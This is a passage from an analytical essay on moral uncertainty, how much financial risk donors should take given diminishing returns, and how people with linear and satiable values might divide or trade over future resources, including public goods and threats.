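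They avoid the problem about the size of the universe by using the probabilities a person has before seeing any evidence, so that discoveries don't change the scale. But that may remove the unbounded theory's influence from the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this reply in a footnote. Someone who knew nothing about the world would have to allow for universes vastly larger than ours. If she gave a 0.1% chance to a universe with 10³⁰ times our resources, that possibility would account for almost all of the unbounded theory's variance. Everything we could achieve in our universe would then be a tiny fraction of the spread, and the bounded theories would determine nearly every choice.

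The pairwise method compares theories two at a time, using the points on which they seem to agree. The unbounded and ceiling-only theories both count suffering linearly, so they seem to agree on how bad the worst future is. The two bounded theories seem to agree on how good the best future is, since the reasons for placing the ceiling at a given level are the same for both. Combining these comparisons puts all three theories on one scale. On that scale, the best future is worth 1 on the unbounded theory but only 0.0001 on the other two, and the upside-focused policy wins easily.

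The choice of method matters even when no dystopia is possible. Suppose a decision-maker can have common-sense utopia for certain or take a 10% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. If the gap between extinction and the best future is set to be the same on every theory, she should gamble only if she is at least 88% sure of the unbounded theory. On the pairwise scale, being 0.07% sure of it is enough.

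Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the variance and pairwise methods the most plausible, and both give the best future more value on the unbounded theory than on the bounded ones. They tentatively infer that unbounded theories should count for more when all the options are better than extinction. When dystopia is possible, the ceiling-only theory can still dominate.

Giving a theory more weight because it puts more at stake can make the expected value of the best use of resources infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Forethought considers rival views about how much better the best uses of resources are than most others. On one view they are ten times better, and on another a thousand times. If the second view gets more weight because of its higher stakes, a view on which they are 100,000 times better should get more still, and one on which they are ten billion times better even more. The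 expected value stays finite only if our confidence in these views falls as fast as the stakes rise, which would be hard to justify. This problem can arise whether we compare theories by variance normalisation or by making them agree about some small fixed difference, such as how bad it is to stub a toe.

### Choosing without a common scale

Other methods avoid comparing amounts of value between theories. The simplest is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Someone who is 40% sure of the unbounded theory and 30% sure of each of the other two would then choose the upside-focused policy, although she is 60% sure that safety is better. She would also have to decide whether to count two similar versions of a theory as one theory or two, since this can change which theory seems most likely to her.

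Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a moral parliament instead. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate before voting. They believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an almost universally disliked option can't win by luck. (Imaginary delegates never find out.)

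If we had equal confidence in the three theories and only the two policies were available, two thirds of the delegates would vote for safety. But they might do better with a compromise. Suppose a third policy offers a 30% chance of the best feasible future, a 55% chance of common-sense utopia, a 15% chance of extinction and no dystopia. It scores 0.30 on the unbounded theory and 0.74 on the other two. If the delegates failed to agree, they would expect a lottery with a one-third chance of the upside-focused policy. That lottery scores 0.23 on the unbounded theory, 0.71 on the doubly bounded theory and −333 on the ceiling-only theory. The compromise scores higher on all three, so every delegate has reason to accept it.

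Linear theories don't dominate this parliament, because their number of delegates doesn't grow with the number of stars at stake. They may still have support beyond total utilitarians. Most theories that cap the value of the whole universe behave like linear theories when the background population is large enough, so their delegates would often vote with the linear ones.

Dividing resources among theories limits the influence of linear ones more directly. In Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*, each theory controls a share of a person's money and time equal to her confidence in it. Suppose she is 60% sure of total utilitarianism, on which preventing existential catastrophe does hundreds of times more good than reducing poverty, and 40% sure of a view that gives priority to people in poverty. Under this approach, she would split her donations 60–40. According to Plant, maximising expected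 choiceworthiness would direct all her donations to preventing existential catastrophe even if she were only 1% sure of total utilitarianism.

The split works because money is divisible. Humanity can't pursue the upside-focused policy with a third of its future if a resulting catastrophe would kill everyone. For indivisible choices, Plant suggests treating the theories like people with different values, who could bargain over time, with one conceding now in return for something later. That isn't much use if the choice might end in extinction.

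Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the bargaining exact with a rule from the mathematician John Nash. For two theories, the rule chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u is an option's value according to a theory, d is the value according to that theory if bargaining fails, and p is one's confidence in the theory. Each additional theory adds another factor. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so it can't change which option scores highest.

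Suppose that, if bargaining fails, each theory gets the policy it ranks lower. If only the two policies are available, Nash's rule recommends a one-third chance of the upside-focused policy and a two-thirds chance of the safety-focused one. The chance of dystopia would be 3.3%, and it would stay the same even if the worst future were a million times worse. The rule should take this into account, since how bad a dystopia would be surely matters to whether one should risk it. If the compromise policy is also available, Nash's rule selects it.

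The result can also depend on how a person divides up her decisions. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give money either to reduce extinction risk or to help local homeless people. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If she applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each, which scores 0 on average on each theory. If she considers the choices together, she should let the two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on each theory.

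Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this kind of problem is widespread. Following one's favourite theory can lead to a series of choices with lower expected value than the opposite choices, according to every theory one has any confidence in. Other methods that avoid comparing value between theories share this fault, and so does variance normalisation.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a moral parliament can make circular choices, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Considering all of a lifetime's decisions together would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. They think some such failure is almost unavoidable if we are to avoid fanaticism, for the reasons Beckstead gave about tiny probabilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. They think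 the best argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism better, though not completely.

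## How much financial risk a donor should take

Donors who invest now to give later already have to decide whether returns to giving are linear. The simple argument for taking large risks starts from the claim that the second life saved matters as much as the first, so saving twice as many lives is twice as good. One donor's money is also tiny compared with what others give to a large cause, so doubling her donation should save about twice as many lives. On this argument, she should be nearly risk-neutral with money.

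Tomasik (2013) sets out this reasoning for people who want to help as much as possible. Donors tend to be as cautious with charity as they are with their own finances, but sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times better about it. On this argument, such a donor should choose riskier investments and a riskier career than most people would, and give everything to the charity with the highest expected value.

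The first step, that value is linear in lives, follows from the same premises as the replication argument. The second, that lives saved are linear in money, depends on what money can buy, and it may be false even if the first is true. So even a total utilitarian can have good reason to invest cautiously.

### When other donors lose money too

Let L(F) be the number of lives saved when everyone together gives F to a cause. A small donation d then saves about

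d × L′(F)

If F stays the same, this is linear in d. But F changes with the markets, because other donors own shares too. Tomasik credits the point to Paul Christiano and cites the crash of 2008–09, when donations to Yale fell by 28% while the market fell by 38%. After a crash, good projects lose funding, so the next dollar does more good, but a donor who holds shares has less to give.

The size of this effect depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose L′(F) is proportional to F^(−η), where η is the curvature. (η equals Pratt's measure of risk aversion multiplied by F.) Returns are linear in funding if η is 0, grow with its square root if η is 0.5, and grow with its logarithm if η is 1. When total funding doubles, the value of the next dollar falls by 23% if η is 0.375, and by half if η is 1.

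Suppose a donor has $1 million and the other donors to her cause have $100 million. She can hold cash, or a risky asset with an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 30%. If nobody else owns the asset, holding it does 10% more good on average than holding cash at any of these curvatures, because her donation is too small to change by much how much good an extra dollar does. If the others have put everything into the same asset, they will give either $150 million or $70 million. In the table, 1 is the good that $1 million does when the others give $100 million.

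| Curvature | Risky asset, others unaffected | Risky asset, others own it too | Cash, others own the risky asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.375 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

If other donors own the risky asset, a small donor does better holding cash when the curvature is above about 0.67. Her own donations are too small to cause much diminishing returns, but she is still exposed to the risk that all the donors share.

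A 2023 online essay gives the example of a billionaire who splits his fortune among 1,000 managers. If the right mix for him is 60% shares and 40% bonds, the thousandth manager shouldn't put everything in shares because she handles only a thousandth of the money. A small donor should likewise consider how much risk all the money for her cause should carry, and invest her own to bring the total closer to that level. With logarithmic returns, the best mix in the example is two thirds in the risky asset. If the other donors already hold that mix, her choice hardly matters, but if they are more cautious, she should take more risk than they do.

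### Small charities and large fortunes

How fast returns diminish varies widely between charities. Tomasik thinks donors to a large charity such as Oxfam can be roughly risk-neutral, although it presumably funds its best projects and hires its best staff first. Returns diminish faster for a start-up charity, because the first money may decide whether it exists, while a windfall of millions would take years to spend well. If it has only a few possible funders, they should make sure that some money will be available. This matters less with many possible funders, since one or two of them will probably do well financially.

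He applies similar reasoning to two altruists who each plan to join a start-up with a 3% chance of paying them $10 million. If they join the same start-up, they have a 3% chance of $20 million between them. If they join unrelated start-ups, they have a 5.9% chance of at least $10 million. The expected money is the same, but joining unrelated start-ups is better if the first $10 million does much more good than the second.

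Tomasik guessed that he could do at most 300 to 500 times as much good with $1 billion as with $1 million. It had taken him years to find a few excellent charities with budgets of about $1 million, and spending $1 billion would have required hundreds. If value is a power function of the amount given, his guess implies a curvature of at least 0.10 to 0.17. That is quite close to linear, but it can still change a decision. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* favours a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because even the larger sum, spread over several years, would raise funding in the relevant sectors by less than 1%. It leans towards a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion. With a power function, the certain billion is the better choice if the curvature is above 0.15.

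Work on extinction risk can have much steeper returns, even for someone whose values are perfectly linear. The 2023 essay imagines building independent safeguards, where a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. If the initial risk is b and each unit of spending multiplies it by p, the chance of survival after spending x is

1 − b × pˣ

The curvature is then x × ln(1/p), which rises with spending. If every $100 million halves the risk, the curvature is about 0.7 when total spending is $100 million and 6.9 when it is $1 billion. Making the future a trillion times more valuable multiplies the value of every option by a trillion, so returns to money diminish just as quickly. A donor who would risk the whole world for a higher expected value may therefore still need to be very cautious with the money for protecting it.

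### The case against unusual risk

The 2023 essay concluded that donors should take only slightly more financial risk than ordinary investors, and about as much as other foundations do. Its author thought large American foundations typically held around 70% in shares, 10% in cash and bonds, and the rest in alternative investments. The essay assumes that a donor should maximise the expected amount of good, and says its conclusion is compatible with accepting a 51% chance of doubling the world. It argues against taking more financial risk only on the grounds that twice the money does less than twice the good.

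Founding a company may suit a small donor better than it suits most people. A founder usually can't sell most of the company, because buyers would suspect that it was worth less than it looked or that the founder would stop working hard. Ordinary founders therefore need extra returns to make up for having so much of their wealth in one place, but a small donor needn't mind this kind of risk. This argument holds only in part, because start-ups also tend to rise and fall with the stock market, often more sharply than established companies. In 2022, the year FTX collapsed, cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell together. If many donors to a cause found companies, the others should invest more cautiously to balance them.

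The essay's author also accepts that returns diminish more slowly when there is a wide range of giving opportunities. Suppose each household's wellbeing is logarithmic in its income. If a donor supports a fixed group of identical households with no other income, quadrupling her budget cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. Now suppose households' incomes are spread evenly from zero upwards, and she raises the poorest to a common floor. With four times the money, she can double the floor and help twice as many households, so the value of the next dollar only halves. The curvature of her returns falls from 1 to 0.5, for much the same reason that a growing population benefits more from extra resources than a fixed one.

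Some people make a weaker argument, that a philanthropist can afford to lose everything because the world would carry on without her contribution, whereas an individual who lost everything would starve. It is weaker because people in rich countries rarely starve when they lose their savings, and if the whole stock market became worthless, many more people would need help. The essay also rejects the appeal to Kelly's betting rule, for the same reason Samuelson did.

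A more technical argument relies on the economist Robert Merton's formula for how much of one's wealth to hold in shares:

share = (expected return on shares − safe interest rate) / (η × variance of returns)

On the essay's market figures, holding 60% of wealth in shares is right only if the curvature is about 4.25. A donor with logarithmic returns should borrow and hold 2.55 times her wealth in shares, and one with a curvature of 0.375 should hold 6.8 times. According to the essay, the formula probably leaves something out, because ordinary households also hold far fewer shares than it recommends, given how they save. Stock markets crash more often than they make equally large jumps, and sudden cuts in spending are costly. A charity that loses funding may have to dismiss staff and move to a smaller office, then spend money to rebuild later. These are strong reasons not to borrow to buy shares,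 but they don't show that the ordinary 60% is right for a donor, who may have weaker reasons for caution than a household.

Another argument compares a community of donors to a young worker, who can put her small savings in shares because her future wages are fairly safe. For the donors, the equivalent of future wages is contributions from people who haven't started giving yet. The essay objects that these contributions are much less predictable than wages, since causes go in and out of fashion, and new donors who founded technology companies get rich when share prices are high. Future giving is then more like shares than wages, which is a reason for donors to invest more safely today.

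Commenters disagreed about how these considerations add up. One thought the considerations listed in the essay favoured more risk than most investors take, partly because the needs of the world's poor depend less on stock markets than an ordinary investor's needs do. The commenter also pointed out that bonds weren't safe either, since US Treasury bonds lost about 13% in 2022.

### How fast returns fall in practice

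The best-known estimate of curvature concerns GiveWell, an organisation that looks for highly cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used a curvature of 0.375 for GiveWell's opportunities in 2021, while treating returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. At a curvature of 0.375, doubling total funding would do about 54% more good.

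The 2023 essay objected that this estimate holds everything else fixed. In a bad economy, governments and poor families also have less to spend on food and medicine, which makes donations more valuable. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that foreign aid, local government budgets and subsistence farming don't move much with share prices from year to year. They probably do over several decades, but if an endowment earns and spends 7% a year, only about a quarter of its current value funds spending more than 20 years away. The employee thought the adjustment was very unlikely to raise the figure from 0.375 to above 1. The essay's author agreed that the true figure for global poverty might be below 1. Neither recommended borrowing to invest.

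How quickly returns fall depends on the kind of work. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, explain that programmes that mostly deliver goods, such as medicines, can grow while losing fairly little cost-effectiveness. Research and advocacy depend more on particular people, so their returns fall faster. GiveWell also has many other donors who would pay for its best opportunities anyway, so returns fall more slowly for an additional funder.

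Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, publishes the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant in global health and wellbeing. Changes in this bar give very different estimates of curvature. Between 2022 and 2023 it rose from roughly 1,150 to 2,100 in the organisation's units, after assets had fallen by about a third. If the fall in assets were the only cause, the curvature would be about 1.5. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the organisation's largest funder's assets had since grown by about half, but the bar had fallen only to 2,000. By the same reasoning, the curvature would be about 0.1. In both periods the organisation was also finding better things to fund, which kept the bar high, and in 2023 it was shifting money to other causes.

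The largest test so far began in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It also halved its bar to 1,000, so it will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, instead of $50. It did this mainly because it expected much more money for such programmes in future, which would make unfunded opportunities harder to find. It warned that much of this money depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

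GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports total grants of $418 million for 2025 and a forecast of around $1 billion for 2026. GiveWell had already lowered its bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Together, these changes suggest a curvature of about 0.33, close to the 2021 estimate. But GiveWell set the new bar before the $1 billion commitment. If the bar now falls to 4.5 times the benchmark, roughly where Coefficient Giving's bar stands in GiveWell's units, the curvature would be 0.66.

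Even that may understate how fast returns fall in a single year, because GiveWell has been looking harder for opportunities. Its research team grew from 38 to 85 people in two years. Someone with one good use for $1 million can't immediately find an equally good use for a second million, but may find one after a few years of research. Returns therefore fall more slowly over the long run than in a single year, provided the money arrives steadily enough to plan for. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls it a big question whether there will be enough concrete plans to fund, and enough leaders ready to carry them out at scale.

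### Risky wealth and risky grants

The volatile assets include shares in AI companies. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, describes donors who keep most of their wealth in one such company but give only to charities with the strongest evidence. He thinks they should instead diversify their wealth and take more risk with their grants.

For a donor whose cause had plenty of other funding, a single company's shares would be mostly a private risk, like the asset that nobody else owned in the example. But many donors in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, own shares in the same few companies. If AI shares crash, most of the movement's funding could crash with them, leaving donors who had diversified to fill the gap. Keeping the shares has been profitable so far. Staff at the AI company Anthropic sold fewer shares than buyers wanted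 in April 2026, and the company's valuation later reached $965 billion. But Lewars cites a study of about 26,000 US companies since 1926, in which most shares returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and 4% of the companies produced the whole market's net gain.

The case for risk is stronger with grants, since one charity's failure doesn't usually make the others fail. Lewars suggests putting about 70% of donations into well-evidenced programmes, and most of the rest into funds that make many risky grants. A reader asked why a donor should give anything to safer programmes, instead of giving everything to whatever had the highest expected value. Lewars thought that was defensible for donors who could tolerate the risk, though he would still back several projects.

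He also warns that someone who makes five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big success, has an 82% chance of having none. That might discourage her or leave her with little to learn from, but it isn't a reason for an impartial donor to avoid such grants. If a thousand donors each made five such grants, they could expect about 200 big successes in total, even though most donors would have none.

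## Dividing the future between people with linear and satiable aims

Unlike donors to the same cause, the people who eventually decide how to use other galaxies may want very different things, which can make it easier for them to agree.

If most people think common-sense utopia is about as good as the future can get, and a minority are total utilitarians, the two groups could divide the future without settling which view is right. Forethought suggests that the majority could settle the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. The total utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority would have over 100 billion stars for a society that needs only one. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that each side might get 99.99% of what it would want if it controlled everything.

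Philosophers call this a moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that makes the world better by each person's standards. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives some examples. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. He agrees to give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor, and both think the world is better as a result. People with opposing aims can also trade. Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers for gun rights and his for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

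The galaxy division works because the two sides care about different places. But people with satiable aims may have little to gain from it. If each group started with half of every galaxy, the majority would already have tens of billions of stars in the Milky Way alone, and the total utilitarians could offer them few things they still wanted. The majority would also lose almost nothing by giving up the distant galaxies, so they might accept little in return if many separate owners were competing to trade. A government that owned all the majority's galaxies could demand much more.

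The majority might also object to what the minority does with its share. MacAskill worries that a society could outlaw whatever blissful state the total utilitarians consider best. Some theories with a low ceiling on value would give people a reason to interfere. For example, someone who aggregates goods and bads separately, with no limit on the bads, might prefer to keep the other galaxies empty rather than let a vast civilisation fill them.

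### A sure share or a lottery

The two sides could instead hold a lottery in which the winner gets everything. A total utilitarian is risk-neutral in resources, so she is indifferent between half the galaxies and a coin flip for all of them. Someone with a low ceiling on value prefers the guaranteed half, because on the bounded curve with k = 1 utopia, half the galaxies are worth almost exactly 1 and the coin flip is worth 0.5.

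Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals made before AI transforms the economy, gives an example in which two great powers value resources logarithmically. Each starts with 10 units. Without an agreement, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and each is equally likely to win. Each power values this gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give it 5,000.

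Both powers would prefer equal shares as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. If value were linear in resources, the favourite would refuse equal shares once its chance rose above 50%.

Caution is therefore a weakness in bargaining. If the odds are even, and value is logarithmic for one power and linear for the other, the first will accept anything above 100 units, while the second will insist on at least 5,000. Both do better with any division within those limits than with the gamble, but the cautious power could end up with very little.

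Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may do better in expectation by compromising than by competing for everything. If both rivals value resources linearly, they gain nothing from removing the risk itself, so they need another reason to compromise, such as avoiding the losses that competing would cause.

People with linear aims can also sell insurance to people with satiable ones. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will open space to private owners. Annie and Bob will have 1,000 units of resources each if that happens and 1 unit each if it doesn't. Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically. She offers him 0.9 units if space stays closed, in return for 400 units if it opens. Her expected holdings rise by about 200 units. Bob gains too, because the 0.9 units would nearly double what he has if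 space stays closed, and he would have given as many as 474 units for them.

If space opens, Annie ends up with 1,400 of their 2,000 units. When resources are plentiful, deals like this move them to people who value them linearly. People have to make these deals early, before they know whether resources will be plentiful, because afterwards the losing side would have no reason to agree. But courts may not enforce a contract over income that doesn't exist yet, and people who sign early may not have thought much about what they value. Forethought cautiously favours allowing such private deals, with safeguards.

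### When both sides have linear aims

Suppose two groups of utilitarians disagree about what happiness is. Each wants as much as possible of its own kind and thinks the other kind worthless. If each group controls half the resources, each gets half the value it could get from all of them. In the best possible trade, they would agree to use all the resources in a way that was almost perfect on both views. Even then, each group would get only about twice as much value as before.

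In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out that a hundredfold gain would require an outcome close to ideal on a hundred different views at once. When shares are unequal, the smaller group can gain more. A group with 1% of resources could in principle gain a hundredfold, but the group with the other 99% could gain only about 1%.

Forethought calls something that serves two views at once a hybrid good. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members have both. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a good deal between two kinds of utilitarian would require a hybrid life that was more than 50% as good as the best life on both views. The exact requirement is a little weaker if the groups can divide resources between several uses. Let a and b be the value of the hybrid on the two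 views, each as a fraction of the most that view could get from the same resources. A trade can then benefit both groups whenever

a + b > 1

For example, suppose a hybrid life is 90% as good as the best life on the first view and 30% as good on the second. The groups could spend 60% of their resources on hybrid lives and the rest on lives that are ideal on the second view. The outcome would be worth 0.54 on the first view and 0.58 on the second, compared with 0.50 on each without a trade.

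MacAskill guesses that hybrids this good are uncommon, because for a utilitarian the very best things are probably far better than things only slightly different. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. Two groups that want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Trade is easier when one group harms another only as a side effect. If a project causes suffering merely because that makes it a little cheaper, people who care about suffering can pay for a different design.

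In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib object that this reasoning treats the stock of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Each would then reach more galaxies, or do more with them, than it could alone.

Groups that agree about nothing else can still gain from sharing technology. Reaching the galaxies sooner adds little, since a century's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, but a discovery that doubled the number of happy lives each star could support would double the value for a total utilitarian. Such gains would run out if technology reached its physical limits. Each star would also still serve only one group's aims at a time, unless a hybrid use could serve several groups well.

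If trade between linear views achieves little, how much each view controls at the start matters a great deal. Forethought guesses that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If 1% of people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of those competing for distant galaxies.

### A good that everyone values slightly

People with linear aims can gain far more from trade if they also share a goal. A moral public good, such as relief of poverty in distant countries, is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. According to Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, the economist Milton Friedman first identified this problem.

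In their model, each person can spend money on three things. "Basics" are things like food and shelter. "Self-sims" are simulations of oneself, or anything else that only the buyer values. "Consensium" is something everyone values a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Person i has the utility function

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is the person's spending on basics, yᵢ is their spending on self-sims, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. There is $100 trillion to spend. It belongs either to one person or to 10 billion people with $10,000 each.

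| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to someone's utility. At $400, this falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of self-sims. People acting alone therefore buy $400 of basics and spend the rest on self-sims. They buy no consensium, because a dollar of it is worth only a five-billionth as much to them.

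Now suppose all 10 billion people agree to contribute equally. Each dollar a person gives up then puts $10 billion into consensium, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so people stop buying self-sims. They also cut their basics to $100, where another dollar of basics adds 0.05. Each person puts the remaining $9,900 into consensium, for a total of $99 trillion.

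The agreement raises everyone's utility from 260 to 505 without anyone becoming more altruistic. But with fewer than 5 billion people, a dollar from each would buy too little consensium to make up for the lost self-sims, so the group would buy none. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor chose these numbers for illustration, and they think people might well value their private projects only thousands or millions of times as much as shared ones. If a million people each valued their own self-sims 1,000 times as much as consensium, and had no other wants, an agreement would make each of them 1,000 times better off.

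The twofold limit doesn't apply to spending on consensium. When two groups want different things, each normally benefits only from its own spending, but everyone values consensium, so each person also benefits from what all the others spend on it.

### Getting people to pay

However, each person does better still if only the others contribute. In the model, someone who kept her $10,000 and spent it as before would have a utility of 755, compared with 505 if she contributed too. If everyone kept their money, each would be back at 260.

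An assurance contract is meant to solve the problem by binding people only if enough others sign. Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation to free-ride, but a single refusal would defeat the contract. If only 90% must sign, most people can expect their own signature to make no difference. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor model 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium 1% as much as a dollar of self-sims. If the contract succeeds, each signatory pays $1 and gets $9 of value, yet it succeeds only 33% of the time.

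Larger groups don't necessarily do better. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much as self-sims, each would get $900 of value for $1, but the chance of success would be only 0.001%. If they valued consensium 0.1% as much as self-sims, the chance of success would be 99%.

People might even change their values to avoid paying. If someone could alter her mind so that she no longer cared about consensium, nobody would ask her to contribute, and other people's money would still further her original aim. If everyone did this, nobody would contribute.

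For these reasons, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think taxation is the best available method. They favour spreading power widely, so that many people share the cost, while keeping governments strong enough to collect taxes. An obvious drawback of taxation is that it makes people pay for things they don't value.

Another approach, evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs no enforcement. The universe may contain a huge number of people who make decisions much as you do. If you fund consensium, that is evidence that they will too, and you value theirs as much as your own. If you buy self-sims instead, they will probably buy self-sims of themselves, which are worthless to you, so you can't expect to free-ride. Even a dictator with nobody on Earth to trade with would have this reason to fund consensium.

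This kind of cooperation depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not the act causes it. Someone who thinks that only the effects of her choice matter will still buy self-sims. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also disagree with one another about how much difference the cooperation would make.

### Preferences for which the result fails

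In the model, people value both self-sims and consensium linearly. The table shows what happens with other preferences when one person holds all 1,000 units of resources and when 100 people hold equal shares of them. Here x is what a person spends on private aims and g is total spending on the shared good.

| Preferences | Share spent on the shared good by one person | By 100 people separately | By 100 people together |
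|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x + 0.05g | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diminishing: √x + 0.1√g | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Private aims satisfied by 1 unit: min(1, x) + 0.005g | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Always 5% for the shared good | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When returns diminish, coordination still helps enormously, but spreading power without it does harm. A single ruler soon satisfies their urgent private wants, while 100 people acting separately would each satisfy their own first.

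If one unit fully satisfies a person's private aims, spreading power does harm even with coordination. The 100 people spend 100 units on themselves before they fund anything else, and a ruler spends only one. (This assumes that they value the shared good too little to give up that first unit for it.)

In the last row, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes any difference. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think this case may be closest to how people behave today, because donors who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a larger share of their income.

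Even with linear preferences, people may not coordinate on the most widely shared good. A nationalist who cares 100 times as much about her country as about consensium would rather join a billion compatriots than 10 billion people worldwide. If everyone in each group gave a dollar, the national group's total would be worth ten times as much to her. A coalition could also pay for something terrible, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which would be worse than its members spending the money on themselves.

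### What people do as they get richer

If selfish aims are satiable and altruistic aims are linear, growing wealth should eventually make people generous. Someone with even a slight altruistic preference would satisfy her selfish aims first, then spend almost everything else on doing good.

This argument is right that as people get richer, more of their spending should go to whichever of their aims has the slowest diminishing returns. But that aim may be selfish. In the model, someone with $400 spends it all on basics, while someone with $1 million and nobody to coordinate with spends 99.96% of it on self-sims.

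The behaviour of today's rich provides little support for the argument. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Across the population, richer people don't give a noticeably larger share of their wealth, and in rich countries they may give a smaller share.

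How much billionaires give today is weak evidence of how much people who own galaxies would give. Suppose someone values her own consumption logarithmically and her giving linearly, but cares so little about others that she gives nothing until she has spent $100 billion on herself. Almost no billionaire with these preferences would give anything, but someone with the same preferences and a thousand trillion dollars would give away 99.99% of it. We can't tell from today's figures whether a billionaire is like this or will always give 6%.

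Patience could have a similar effect to wealth. People who care as much about the distant future as about today tend to save more, so their share of total wealth should grow. Forethought notes that they might be saving for themselves or for a mistaken ideology, and that the most important decisions could come before their savings have grown.

The timing of a bargain matters too. If people divided up distant resources today, many would settle for a comfortable life. Once they have that, their remaining wants may be linear in resources, so a small share would no longer satisfy them. This is an argument for dividing the galaxies early, although people would then know less about what they were giving up.

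### Threats

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he thinks worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Both outcomes are worse for Bob than if Alice had never existed.

Moral trade can encourage threats, because it reveals what people will pay to prevent. If vegetarians started paying farmers to close factory farms, someone could plan the worst possible farm just to be paid not to open it. The payment does no good unless the farm would otherwise have opened. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. It is hard to solve, since even an honest person may not know what she would have done without the deal. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion was his biggest worry about a future with widely distributed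 power and trade.

Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the gains from trade. Suppose people use a fraction t of all resources to carry out threats and the rest for good purposes, and each unit used for a threat does w times as much harm as a unit used well does good. On a linear theory, the value of the future, as a share of the maximum, is

(1 − t) − wt

If w is 1, the future is worth more than extinction as long as threats use less than half the resources. If w is 99, threats that use 1% of resources cancel out everything good.

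Theories with a ceiling on value can be more or less vulnerable to threats than this. If a theory applies the ceiling to goods and bads combined (joint aggregation), some threats can be tolerable, provided bads don't weigh much more than goods. If it values goods and bads separately (separate aggregation), the bads from carried-out threats can cancel most or all of the value. People who care mainly about preventing suffering have the most to lose, since they bear the risk of threats and gain less from trade.

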